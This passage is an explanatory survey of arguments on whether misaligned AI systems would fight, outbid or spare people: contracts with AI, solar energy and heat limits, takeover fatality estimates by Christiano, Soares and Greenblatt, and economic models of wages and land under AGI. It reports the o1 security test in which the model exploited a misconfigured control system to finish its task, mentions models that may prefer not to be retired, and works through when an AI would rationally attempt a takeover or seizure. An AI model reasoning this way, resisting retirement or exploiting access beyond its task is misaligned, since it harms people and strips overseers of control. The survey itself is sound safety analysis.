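The AI system's promises raise a different problem, since it may become much stronger before it has to keep them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, might make its commitments verifiable. An AI system might also delegate later bargaining to a successor trained to follow a particular approach. People cannot be inspected in the same way, so their promises would still depend on courts, reputation or payment in advance.

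### Enforcement and growing power

Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other, since the winner of a war could abolish the court. They rely on small contracts because ordinary courts can enforce those. But an AI system strong enough to defeat the courts could break small contracts too, and would honor them only as long as it wanted to keep trading.

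They limit their argument to systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would take a serious risk in a war. They think comparative advantage may keep humans useful as trading partners even to some systems far more capable than humans. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's introduction to his paper, was less hopeful about bargaining with much stronger systems, remarking that for ants, negotiating with humans looks like a small part of the problem of survival.

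Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights which benefit both sides avoid the danger of a preventive war. The four-year example suggests that this depends on how large the benefits are and who will get them. In that example, trade raises the total from 100 to 120 a year, but people still do better by attacking. If trade raised the total to 133, they would narrowly prefer to wait, but only if the AI system gave them everything in the first year and kept sharing the gains equally after it became strong. If it later gave them only what they could get by war, the total would have to exceed 212 for them to prefer waiting.

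Contract rights could also speed up the shift in power. Salib and Goldstein see it as an advantage that AI systems could acquire computing capacity one unit at a time instead of seizing it all at once, but each unit might also improve the AI systems' chances in a war. In the original example, where war leaves 80 to the winner and both sides share the gains from peace equally, a sale that adds 1 to the total gives people 0.5. If the sale also raises the AI system's chance of winning by one percentage point, people lose 0.8, which leaves them 0.3 worse off overall even though the seller of the computers may make a good profit.

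Defenders of AI rights can reply that companies will go on giving their AI systems more computing capacity whether or not the systems can own any. The case for rights then depends on how much they would add to that growth, and on whether the systems would be less inclined to use their power against people if they had property to lose. Salib and Goldstein do not regard rights as a complete solution. They would also impose legal duties on AI systems, which are easier to enforce once a system owns something that a court can take away.

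## Physical limits on matter and energy, and goals without an upper bound

In the economic models, people and an AI system had 100 units to divide, or 120 if they traded. Both sides of the dispute also argue from the real total of matter and energy. Defenders of the catastrophe argument point out that this total is finite, so a system that always wants more must eventually want what people have. Some of their opponents reply that the Solar System is so large that such a system could leave Earth alone and lose very little.

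### The energy budget

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, according to both NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* and HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a reference page from Georgia State University. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it carries 1,361.5 watts per square metre, the figure in UNLV's *Earth's energy budget*. Earth blocks as much of this light as a flat disc with the same radius of 6,371 kilometres, so it intercepts

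π × (6.371 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361.5 W/m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29 percent of this sunlight, according to NASA. Earth absorbs the rest, which NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* gives as about 240 watts per square metre on average, or 122,000 terawatts over the whole surface.

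People use very little of this directly. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which they get from food. Growing that food takes far more sunlight, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. People also use roughly 20 terawatts of fuel and electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The last column of the table shows how many times those 55 gigawatts would have to double to reach each of the other figures.

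| | Terawatts | Doublings from data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 0 |
| All human bodies | 0.8 | 4 |
| All human use of fuel and electricity | about 20 | 8.5 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1,220 | 14.4 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 174,000 | 21.6 |
| The Sun's whole output | 383 trillion | 52.6 |

If data centres doubled their energy use every year, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 53 years, or in about 210 years if they doubled it every four years. Exponential growth can therefore exhaust even an enormous energy supply quickly. However, nobody knows whether growth could continue that far, and nobody has built anything that collects a star's entire output.

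Matter is distributed just as unevenly. The Sun has the mass of 333,000 Earths and makes up more than 99.8 percent of the Solar System's mass. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay, treats the Sun as the main resource to acquire for a system whose goal is to compute as much as possible. The theoretical limit on a computer's speed depends on its energy, most of which is in its mass, and there is no comparable mass within four light-years.

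### Waste heat

Heat would become a problem for computers on Earth long before anyone needed all of the Sun's energy. Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth has to become about 0.25 percent hotter to radiate 1 percent more. Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, so the increase would be about 0.6 °C. Feedbacks such as melting ice would probably add to that.

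Data centres would reach this point after 14 or 15 doublings. After 21 doublings, they would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the same formula gives a temperature rise of almost 50 °C. People could not survive that heat, although suitably built machines might.

This calculation assumes that the energy comes from nuclear reactors, fossil fuels or collectors in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they need land. Earth's surface absorbs about 163 watts per square metre on average. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, they would have to cover about a quarter of the world's land to supply 1,220 terawatts. Much of the best land for panels is also good for farming.

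Heat is central to the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The Spectator's account, tiny fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* lists the need to keep Earth cool among the book's reasons an AI system would not want people around. But the heat limit could also be a reason to put the largest computers in space, where their heat would harm nobody, if launches were cheap enough.

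### The billionaire and the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers the claim that AI systems would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is large. He imagines that they surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). If they left a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, they would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy they could collect. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to.

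Yudkowsky stresses that this point is narrow. Arnault might well spend 77 dollars on something he wanted, and an AI system that cared about people might well leave the gap. But if developers knew how to make a system care about people, they would not need to rely on the Solar System being large. Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

People might hope to buy their sunlight instead, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for 77 dollars. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he would not pay 77 dollars if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Whether people could earn enough to pay for land and energy depends on prices and wages as well as physics.

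### What sparing people costs different goals

The loss of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a system with a linear goal, for which twice the resources are worth twice as much. Some other goals have diminishing returns, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Others saturate, meaning that resources beyond a certain amount add no value.

The table compares one goal of each kind in two situations. In the first, only Earth's resources are available, and the system leaves half of them to people. In the second, the system has the whole Sun and leaves Earth the sunlight that reaches it. The figures show how much of the possible value the system gives up by leaving those resources.

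| How value grows with resources | Leaving people half of Earth's resources | Leaving Earth its sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing at 1% of Earth's resources | nothing | nothing |
| As the square root of resources | 29% | 1 part in 4.4 billion |
| In proportion to resources | 50% | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

The kind of goal matters a great deal in the first situation. In the second, even the linear goal loses almost nothing.

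The shape of a system's goal also affects whether it would fight. Suppose a system could lawfully have 1 percent of all resources, but would get nothing if it tried and failed to seize everything. With a linear goal, it should try if its chance of success is above 1 percent. With the square-root goal, 1 percent of the resources provides 10 percent of the value, so it needs a chance above 10 percent. With a goal that saturates at 1 percent, it should never try. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very risk averse and paying them for their work. Like a system with the square-root goal, a risk-averse system would prefer a reliable income to a gamble on having everything.

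Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable system could be satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, they note that a diver who has enough oxygen stops trying to get more, but would still take an easy chance to become much richer or improve the world. A person with both limited and open-ended desires can always use more resources. The same would be true of an AI system with complicated goals if even one of them could never be fully satisfied. The system might also keep checking its work, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, or build defences against aliens that might arrive millions of years later.

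An AI system with a small unbounded desire for resources would not necessarily take large risks to satisfy it. If its lawful income already satisfies almost everything it cares about, attempting a takeover in which it could lose everything is worthwhile only if success is nearly certain. But it would still take any resources it could get at no risk, so the unbounded desire may make little difference until people can no longer resist, and then matter a great deal.

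A goal with an upper bound may still require a lot of matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system might be satisfied only once it had a whole solar system or galaxy, and that it might choose ours.

### Is survival cheap enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considers a system that is completely indifferent to people. Like the agent in his theorems with Benson-Tilsen, this system would use Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere. It would burn plants and animals for fuel if they yielded more energy than it used to collect them. Soares says, from memory, that the living matter on a square metre of Earth holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there.

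On that figure, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, and the Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond. The fuel would be of little use to a system that already had the Sun's energy. It could be more useful for reaching that point sooner, and Soares argues that even a small head start would let the system reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

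Soares's other argument does not depend on scarcity. People who had built one superintelligent system might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little more energy than the person's own body.

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, not 99 percent. He thought Soares should have estimated how much an AI system would gain by killing everyone. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and most human societies would spend a far larger share than that to protect the environment or to avoid killing people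 they mostly do not care about. If the gain were that small, a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh it, but a slight preference for killing them would matter just as much.

Christiano thought an AI system was more likely to kill people for one of three reasons than out of complete indifference. AI systems at war with one another might need to grab resources quickly. A fairly weak system might kill people to make its threats believable or because it could not control them otherwise. Or a system might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as building a data centre the size of the Earth.

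Soares replied that he had only meant to describe what a completely indifferent system would do. He thought it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity instead of keeping the original. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, suggests that an AI system might want to edit people, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony. If it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish, even a wish to destroy humanity. If it counted all animals almost equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

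These examples show that caring slightly about people does not guarantee them a good life. They are weaker evidence that people would die, since some of the examples, such as enforcing the values of the 2020s forever, leave people alive. Christiano's argument is mainly about survival, while Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether people would flourish.

### What delay costs

Christiano and Soares both treat lost time as a large part of what an AI system would give up by sparing people. To keep Earth habitable, the system might have to build its first factories more slowly or put more of them in space. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

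The loss from such a delay can be estimated from the expansion of the universe. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. That distance shrinks by one light-year for each year of delay. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year, or one part in 66 billion each month. For a patient system that wanted as many galaxies as possible, this would be the largest loss from sparing people, but it would still be tiny.

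In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI system could eventually use. Keeping them alive in shelters would take less than preserving Earth as it is. A system could also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources, but Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who would object to it.

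He gives three reasons why slight concern might still not save people. The first is impatience. If a system valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its plans by almost 1 percent. But such a system would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept payment now.

The second reason is competition. Suppose two AI systems start with equal industries that double in size every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share of the total falls from a half to a third. If both stopped for that month, they would lose almost nothing. They could solve the problem by agreeing to stop together, provided each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

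The third reason is neglect. People and organizations often fail to do things they would like to do, even when these would require almost no effort or resources, because they never get round to them. An AI system might do the same.

Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have taken over and roughly estimates what would happen to people. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it exists and suffices. Stronger motives and slower growth improve the odds slightly, and he puts the risk of extinction from industrial growth at 15 percent. He then adds the risks that AI systems would kill people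 to win or keep power, or because they wanted to, and arrives at a 25 percent chance of extinction. His expected death toll is about half of all people.

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that AI systems would have even a slight reason to keep people alive. If that figure is right, rather than 85 percent, industrial growth alone would probably kill everyone. The disagreement is mainly about what AI systems will want and whom they might meet, which measurements of the Sun cannot settle.

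Even Greenblatt's more hopeful outcomes begin after people have lost control. If AI systems used the whole Sun but left Earth the sunlight it now receives, people could keep as much *absolute power* as they have today, but they would have only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Their *relative power* would be almost nothing, and they would keep that sunlight only as long as the AI systems allowed it.

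### Before and after expansion into space

Keeping humans alive would take only a small share of AI systems' resources once those systems had expanded beyond Earth, but not before. Until then, almost everything they could use is on Earth, where people own most of the land and run the power stations. If data centres used a hundred times as much electricity as in 2025, they would need 5.5 terawatts, more than a quarter of all the energy people use today. Someone would have to build new supplies or give up existing ones, and disputes over electricity for data centres have already begun. For a system that could use the Sun's entire output, 5.5 terawatts would be about one part in 70 trillion of its supply.

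People are also in a stronger position in the first period, because they can refuse permission for a power station or cut off its fuel. An AI system would have to give up more to leave people their share in that period, but it would also risk more by taking it. In the second period, it would give up almost nothing by leaving them their share, but people might have no way to make it do so.

The transition from Earth to space may be the most dangerous time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a system that wanted only a few solar systems would have to begin on Earth, and the simplest way to get them might leave Earth uninhabitable. Christiano likewise thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible threat than a Dyson sphere. A system that planned to be generous later could do great harm while still building the factories and rockets it needed to leave.

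It therefore matters whether cheap space launches or self-copying machines come first. If launches became cheap early, AI systems could move most of their growth into space while people still controlled most of Earth. If machines could copy themselves on the ground long before they could leave, they could use up much of Earth's land or its capacity to lose heat. We can calculate these physical limits, but we can't use them to predict which development would come first.

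### From finite resources to conflict

The argument that finite resources lead to conflict depends on at least three further conditions: at least one AI system wants more than people leave it, it wants things people also need, and it has no better place to get them.

An unbounded goal meets the first condition, and so does a large enough bounded goal. The second condition is easy to meet for energy, which both machines and people need, but harder to meet for the metal in a distant asteroid. A system can also harm people without competing with them for resources. For example, a data centre that runs on imported fuel takes no sunlight from a farm, but its heat could still ruin the harvest.

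The third condition is the most difficult. A system that could use every source at once would use Earth's too, but a growing system has a limited number of machines. If a machine produced 10 units a year on the Moon and 6 on contested land, after subtracting the resources spent dealing with the owners, the system should send its machines to the Moon until the best remaining sites there yielded less than 6. Using the Moon first would only postpone the conflict. If the system's industry doubled every year, it could grow from a thousandth of the Moon's capacity to all of it in ten years.

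Even when all three conditions hold, a system may have a reason not to take more. It may care slightly about people, have promised to leave them alone, or fear the consequences of failure. The less it would gain from taking more, the more easily such a reason could outweigh the gain.

Conflict can also arise when resources are plentiful. Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence would still apply if the Solar System were a million times larger, because people could still build one. Scarcity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict, although it makes conflict more likely between agents that always want more.

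### Do trained systems have unbounded goals?

Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its internal numbers. According to Mowshowitz, the book compares examining these numbers to reading a person's DNA, which reveals some basic traits but very little about how the person will behave. Researchers must therefore infer goals from behaviour, and the evidence so far is ambiguous.

Yudkowsky's main example is a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a computer and retrieve a short piece of text, but the target computer failed to start. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used that system to start a new copy of the target that output the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems rewards this kind of persistence, and that companies will keep building more persistent systems because they are more profitable.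 The episode shows persistence, but the task was complete once the model had the text, and persistence at a finite task does not imply a goal without an upper bound.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the distinction to matter less as systems become more capable. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they argue that a lazy system might find it easiest to build a hard-working one to do everything for it. They also think that a mechanism that pursues a result is simpler than one that pursues it a little and then stops, so training would probably produce only superficial laziness. These are predictions about future systems. An engineer who built limits into a system would also have to make it apply those limits to anything it built.

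Other evidence suggests that some AI goals would take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, reports signs that existing models seek whatever is rewarded in training. If a model only wanted a grader to give its work a high score, its developers could give it one. Some models may also prefer not to be retired, or want to keep publishing on a blog. Redwood Research recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences if they have not caught the model behaving dangerously and if doing so would not make it less useful or much more ambitious. Refusing would needlessly make a cooperative relationship hostile.

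But a desire for reward can require a lot of resources if the system also wants to make sure nobody ever takes the reward away. Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* describes a 2022 paper in which an advanced agent uses all available resources to secure its reward, while people need some of the same resources to grow food and keep the lights on. Getting one high score takes almost no energy, but no amount of energy could make a system completely certain that its scores would stay high forever. To say whether a model's goal has an upper bound, researchers would need to know whether it wants a high score or certainty that its scores will stay high. A model that has never had the chance to protect its scores may behave the same way in either case.

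## Economic models of people and AI bidding for the same land and energy

An AI system could deprive people of land and energy without breaking any law, by outbidding them. How much land and energy people could afford would depend on what they earned by trading with AI-run firms and on what they already owned.

### Comparative advantage

Optimists often appeal to *comparative advantage*, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out two centuries ago. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some kinds of work than in others. Suppose an AI-run machine and an islander can each make shirts or medicine:

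| | Shirts per day | Doses of medicine per day | Doses given up for each shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Islander | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The machine is twice as good at shirts and ten times as good at medicine. But each shirt takes it as long as five doses, while the islander gives up only one dose to sew a shirt. Without trade, suppose each spends half the day on each product. With trade, the islander sews all day and sells four shirts for three doses each, and the machine spends only 30 percent of its day sewing. Both then do better:

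| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 shirts, 50 doses | 10 shirts, 58 doses |
| Islander | 5 shirts, 5 doses | 6 shirts, 12 doses |

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* applies this reasoning to AI systems that outdo people at everything and concludes that such systems might still serve their own goals better by cooperating.

The principle implies that the islander will get more than she could make alone, but not that she will get enough to live on. The LessWrong post *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who will get the gains. The example also has only one machine and assumes that the islander could go back to working alone. The result changes if the machine's owner can cheaply make a thousand copies of it, or can outbid her for the land under her workshop.

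### Replication cost as a ceiling on wages

Suppose anyone can hire another machine for $2 a day. The islander sews half as many shirts as a machine, so half a machine-day, costing $1, replaces a day of her work. Nobody will pay her more than $1 a day. If she made medicine instead, a tenth of a machine-day would replace a day of her work, and she could earn at most 20 cents.

At these prices, a shirt costs 10 cents and a dose 2 cents, so her wage buys ten shirts or 50 doses. Food is different because it needs land. Suppose the plot that feeds one person could hold solar panels instead, and a data-centre operator offers $2.50 a day for it. With another 50 cents for seed and labour, a day's food costs $3. An islander with no other income can now buy only a third of the food she needs, even if 10,000 machines sew 200,000 shirts a day, compared with the 10,000 that the island's 1,000 workers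 used to sew. Growing her own food wouldn't help, because she would have to pay the same rent for a plot.

Her neighbour, who owns such a plot, receives $2.50 in rent as well as the $1 wage, and can buy food with 50 cents to spare. If the rent rose to $25, food would cost $25.50 and the neighbour would have $26. Someone who owned two plots would be much better off than before.

### Smith's argument from limited computing

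In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that people might keep well-paid work even if AI becomes better at every task. His argument works only if AI faces a limit that people don't, and he thinks computing capacity, or *compute*, could be one.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value if an AI system uses it for a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, and the human doctor should see the patient instead.

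Whether she earns a good living depends on the price of compute. Replacing an hour of her work would take a fifth of that compute. If the whole amount rents for $2,000, replacing her would cost $400, more than the $200 her work is worth, so she could earn up to $200. If the rent fell to $500, replacing her would cost $100, and she could earn no more than that. Smith replies that a richer society would find more uses for AI, so compute would stay valuable however much of it there was. That could happen, but only if demand keeps pace with supply, which comparative advantage does not guarantee. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more broadly that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world very different from the one it was made for.

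Smith accepts that his argument could fail over energy, which both people and AI need. If producing more compute took only more energy, AI's owners might bid up its price until people could not afford food, much as cars once displaced horses from city land. He thinks the rising cost of chip factories makes this less likely. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the economic danger was AI using up the land and energy people need, rather than taking all the jobs. He favoured some legal limit on data centres.

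### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the ceiling on wages for a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work, given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

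output = *A* × (machines' compute + compute needed to replicate all human work)

where *A* is the value that one unit of compute produces. Each worker's wage is *A* times the compute it would take to replicate her. She earns most by doing whatever would take the most compute to replicate, which is why the islander should sew.

Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper itself raises only the possibility that much of today's work will never be automated. This would not protect wages, since people would keep these jobs only while they did them for less than the compute would cost.

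Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this model, because compute grows and the human contribution does not. The decline could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers, so computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them. Computers could overtake people sooner if AI needed much less compute than a brain to do the same work.

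Wages need not fall when labour's share of income does. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so total wages cannot end up below their old level. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone that also needed farmland and electricity would have to compete with data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. But a rise in this total would not help people who own no land if it came from rents.

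### When land is fixed

Barnett, who expects AI systems to prefer trade to war, nevertheless thinks that trade could leave workers unable to feed themselves. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he uses a standard formula for output:

output = *A* × labour*ᵃ* × capital*ᵇ* × land*ᶜ*

*A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. If AGI can replace any worker, building more of it is like adding labour. Investment can increase capital too, but not land, so each extra worker eventually adds less to output and wages fall.

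A simplified version leaves out capital and the cost of machines, sets *A* at 10, and gives labour and land an exponent of 1/2 each. The island has 100 people and 100 plots of land. It then adds 9,900 machines that each work as well as a person:

| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and machine | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wage | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rent per plot | 5 | 50 |

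If a person needs 1 unit of output a year to survive, wages fall below subsistence even though output has grown tenfold. But an exponent of 1/2 exaggerates the importance of land. With an exponent of 0.1, the same increase in labour would cut wages by only 37 percent. Wages would fall faster if other inputs were poorer substitutes for land than this formula assumes.

Better technology raises *A*, and wages with it. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, only the cost of sustaining workers would stop wages from falling further. In a human economy, wages below subsistence eventually reduce the number of workers, which pushes wages up again. AGI could remove this floor if it needed less energy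 than a person to do the same work. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds don't come from the formula, which shows only how wages could fall that far.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Automation takes tasks away from workers, while investment in capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They simulated four scenarios:

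| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at first, then a slow remainder | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

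Given the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages in the two AGI scenarios end up at a little over a third of their starting level and stay there while output grows by 18 percent a year. That would be a severe loss, but many workers in rich countries could survive on a third of their present wages.

The outlook for wages is worse if land or minerals are in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such a resource earned 10 percent of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years. After 25 years, labour was no longer scarcer than capital, even though there were always tasks that only people could do. When they instead let AI speed up research, wages rose ever faster. They expect both effects to matter, and they expect fixed resources to eventually slow research as well as production. They did not combine the two effects in one model.

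Society might also keep some jobs human by choice. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, discusses a related candidate for what would stay scarce, the "relational sector", where customers partly want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always hold. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI system that matched the best in the world. These jobs also depend on other people's incomes, because a priest needs parishioners who can pay, and an AI system with its own money might not want a priest.

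### Who owns the scarce things

In the island example, the same machines ruin some people and enrich others:

| What each islander owns | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but their labour | 5 | 0.5 |
| One plot of land | 10 | 50.5 |
| One plot and 99 machines | 10 | 100 |

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has an interest in this conclusion. Their argument applies to people with enough investments, and the rest would need transfers or a stake in the new wealth. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns.

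The island could help people without land in several ways:

| Policy | Total output | Income of an islander who owns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Allow only 2,400 machines | 5,000 | 1 |
| Reserve 20 plots for people to work and share | 9,347 | 4.5 |
| Tax land rents at 10% and share the money | 10,000 | 5.5 |

Limiting the machines is the most wasteful policy here because it halves output and raises wages only to subsistence. Korinek and Suh likewise find that slower automation could benefit workers considerably, but society would forgo a growing fraction of output. The land tax wastes no output because the amount of land stays the same however heavily the island taxes it. People who own no land end up slightly better off than before the machines arrived. On these figures, the island could easily support everyone if somebody could collect the tax.

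Landowners can also lose *relative power* while their *absolute power* grows. If each islander owns one plot and an AI-run firm owns all the machines, the islanders' incomes rise fivefold, but their share of the island's income falls from 100 percent to about half. The firm receives the other half. If it saved everything it earned and land sold for 20 times its yearly rent, it could buy every plot in about 14 years. Islanders who spent the proceeds would then have only their wages. A law against selling a family's last plot would prevent this while still letting the family rent it out.

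### Whether property would last

These models assume that everyone respects property rights, so owners get their rent. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that AI systems may one day successfully demand to own themselves. Foresight Institute's hopes for cooperation depend on each party being small compared with the rest of the world. If one party grew large enough, others could no longer count on it to deal with them voluntarily.

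Cheap copies also give AI systems less reason to keep trading with people. In the shirt example, the machine gained eight doses because it bought shirts for three doses each. If there were enough machines to make both products, competition would push the price of a shirt up to five doses, which is what a machine gives up to sew one itself. The islander would get a better price, but the machine's owner would no longer gain by buying from her. This would greatly weaken Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems would keep the peace for the sake of future trade.

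High rents make people's property more tempting to seize. If the islanders own all the land and the firm owns the machines, the firm pays them about half of the island's output, almost all as rent. Output would fall by only 0.5 percent if they stopped working, so the firm could about double its income by seizing the land. If it cared only about income and would be left with nothing if it failed, seizure would be worthwhile once its chance of success rose above about 50 percent. The islanders' courts and police could keep that chance low only while they still answered to the islanders.

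## Institutional analysis of shared decisions and human influence

The island has only one parliament, and its laws apply to people and AI-run firms alike. The defenders' second reply to critics such as Barnett rests on this point. They argue that everyone can grow richer at once, but influence over what happens is rivalrous, so if AI systems gain more of it, people must have less.

### Divisible and single outcomes

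An outcome is *divisible* if each party can have its own version of it. Islanders can eat fish while a data centre runs on solar power, without the islanders and the data centre's operators having to agree. An outcome is *single* if everyone has to live with the same one. A law is single within the territory it covers. War is also single, because the island can't be both at war and at peace with the same neighbour. The climate is single for the whole planet.

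Institutions can divide some outcomes that everyone would otherwise have to share. For example, an island could split into two districts with different laws on working hours, or reserve its port for fishing boats by day and AI-run freighters by night. It could not divide the temperature of the surrounding sea in this way.

A single outcome causes conflict only if the parties want different things, as Tarsney's friends do with their pizza. Even parties who disagree about every decision can gain by bargaining if they care most about different ones. Suppose parliament must set the port's fees and choose a site for a reactor, and people and an AI bloc want opposite things on both. Winning on the reactor is worth 9 to people and 1 to the AI bloc, while winning on the fees is worth 1 to people and 9 to the AI bloc. If they toss a coin for each decision, each side's expected total is 5. If people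 concede the fees in return for their choice of reactor site, each side gets 9. The bargain is positive-sum in welfare, although each decision could go only one way. But people could make this bargain only because the AI bloc needed their consent.

### Counting votes

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) introduced one of the best-known measures of how much influence a voting rule gives each member of a committee. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on the orders in which members could join, one at a time, the side in favour of a proposal. In each order, the member whose vote completes the majority is *pivotal*, and LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* describes this member as the most essential to the alliance. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

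Suppose three human blocs on the island's council have one vote each, and two votes pass a proposal. The blocs can line up in six orders, and whichever comes second is pivotal. Each bloc comes second in two of the six, so each has an index of 1/3.

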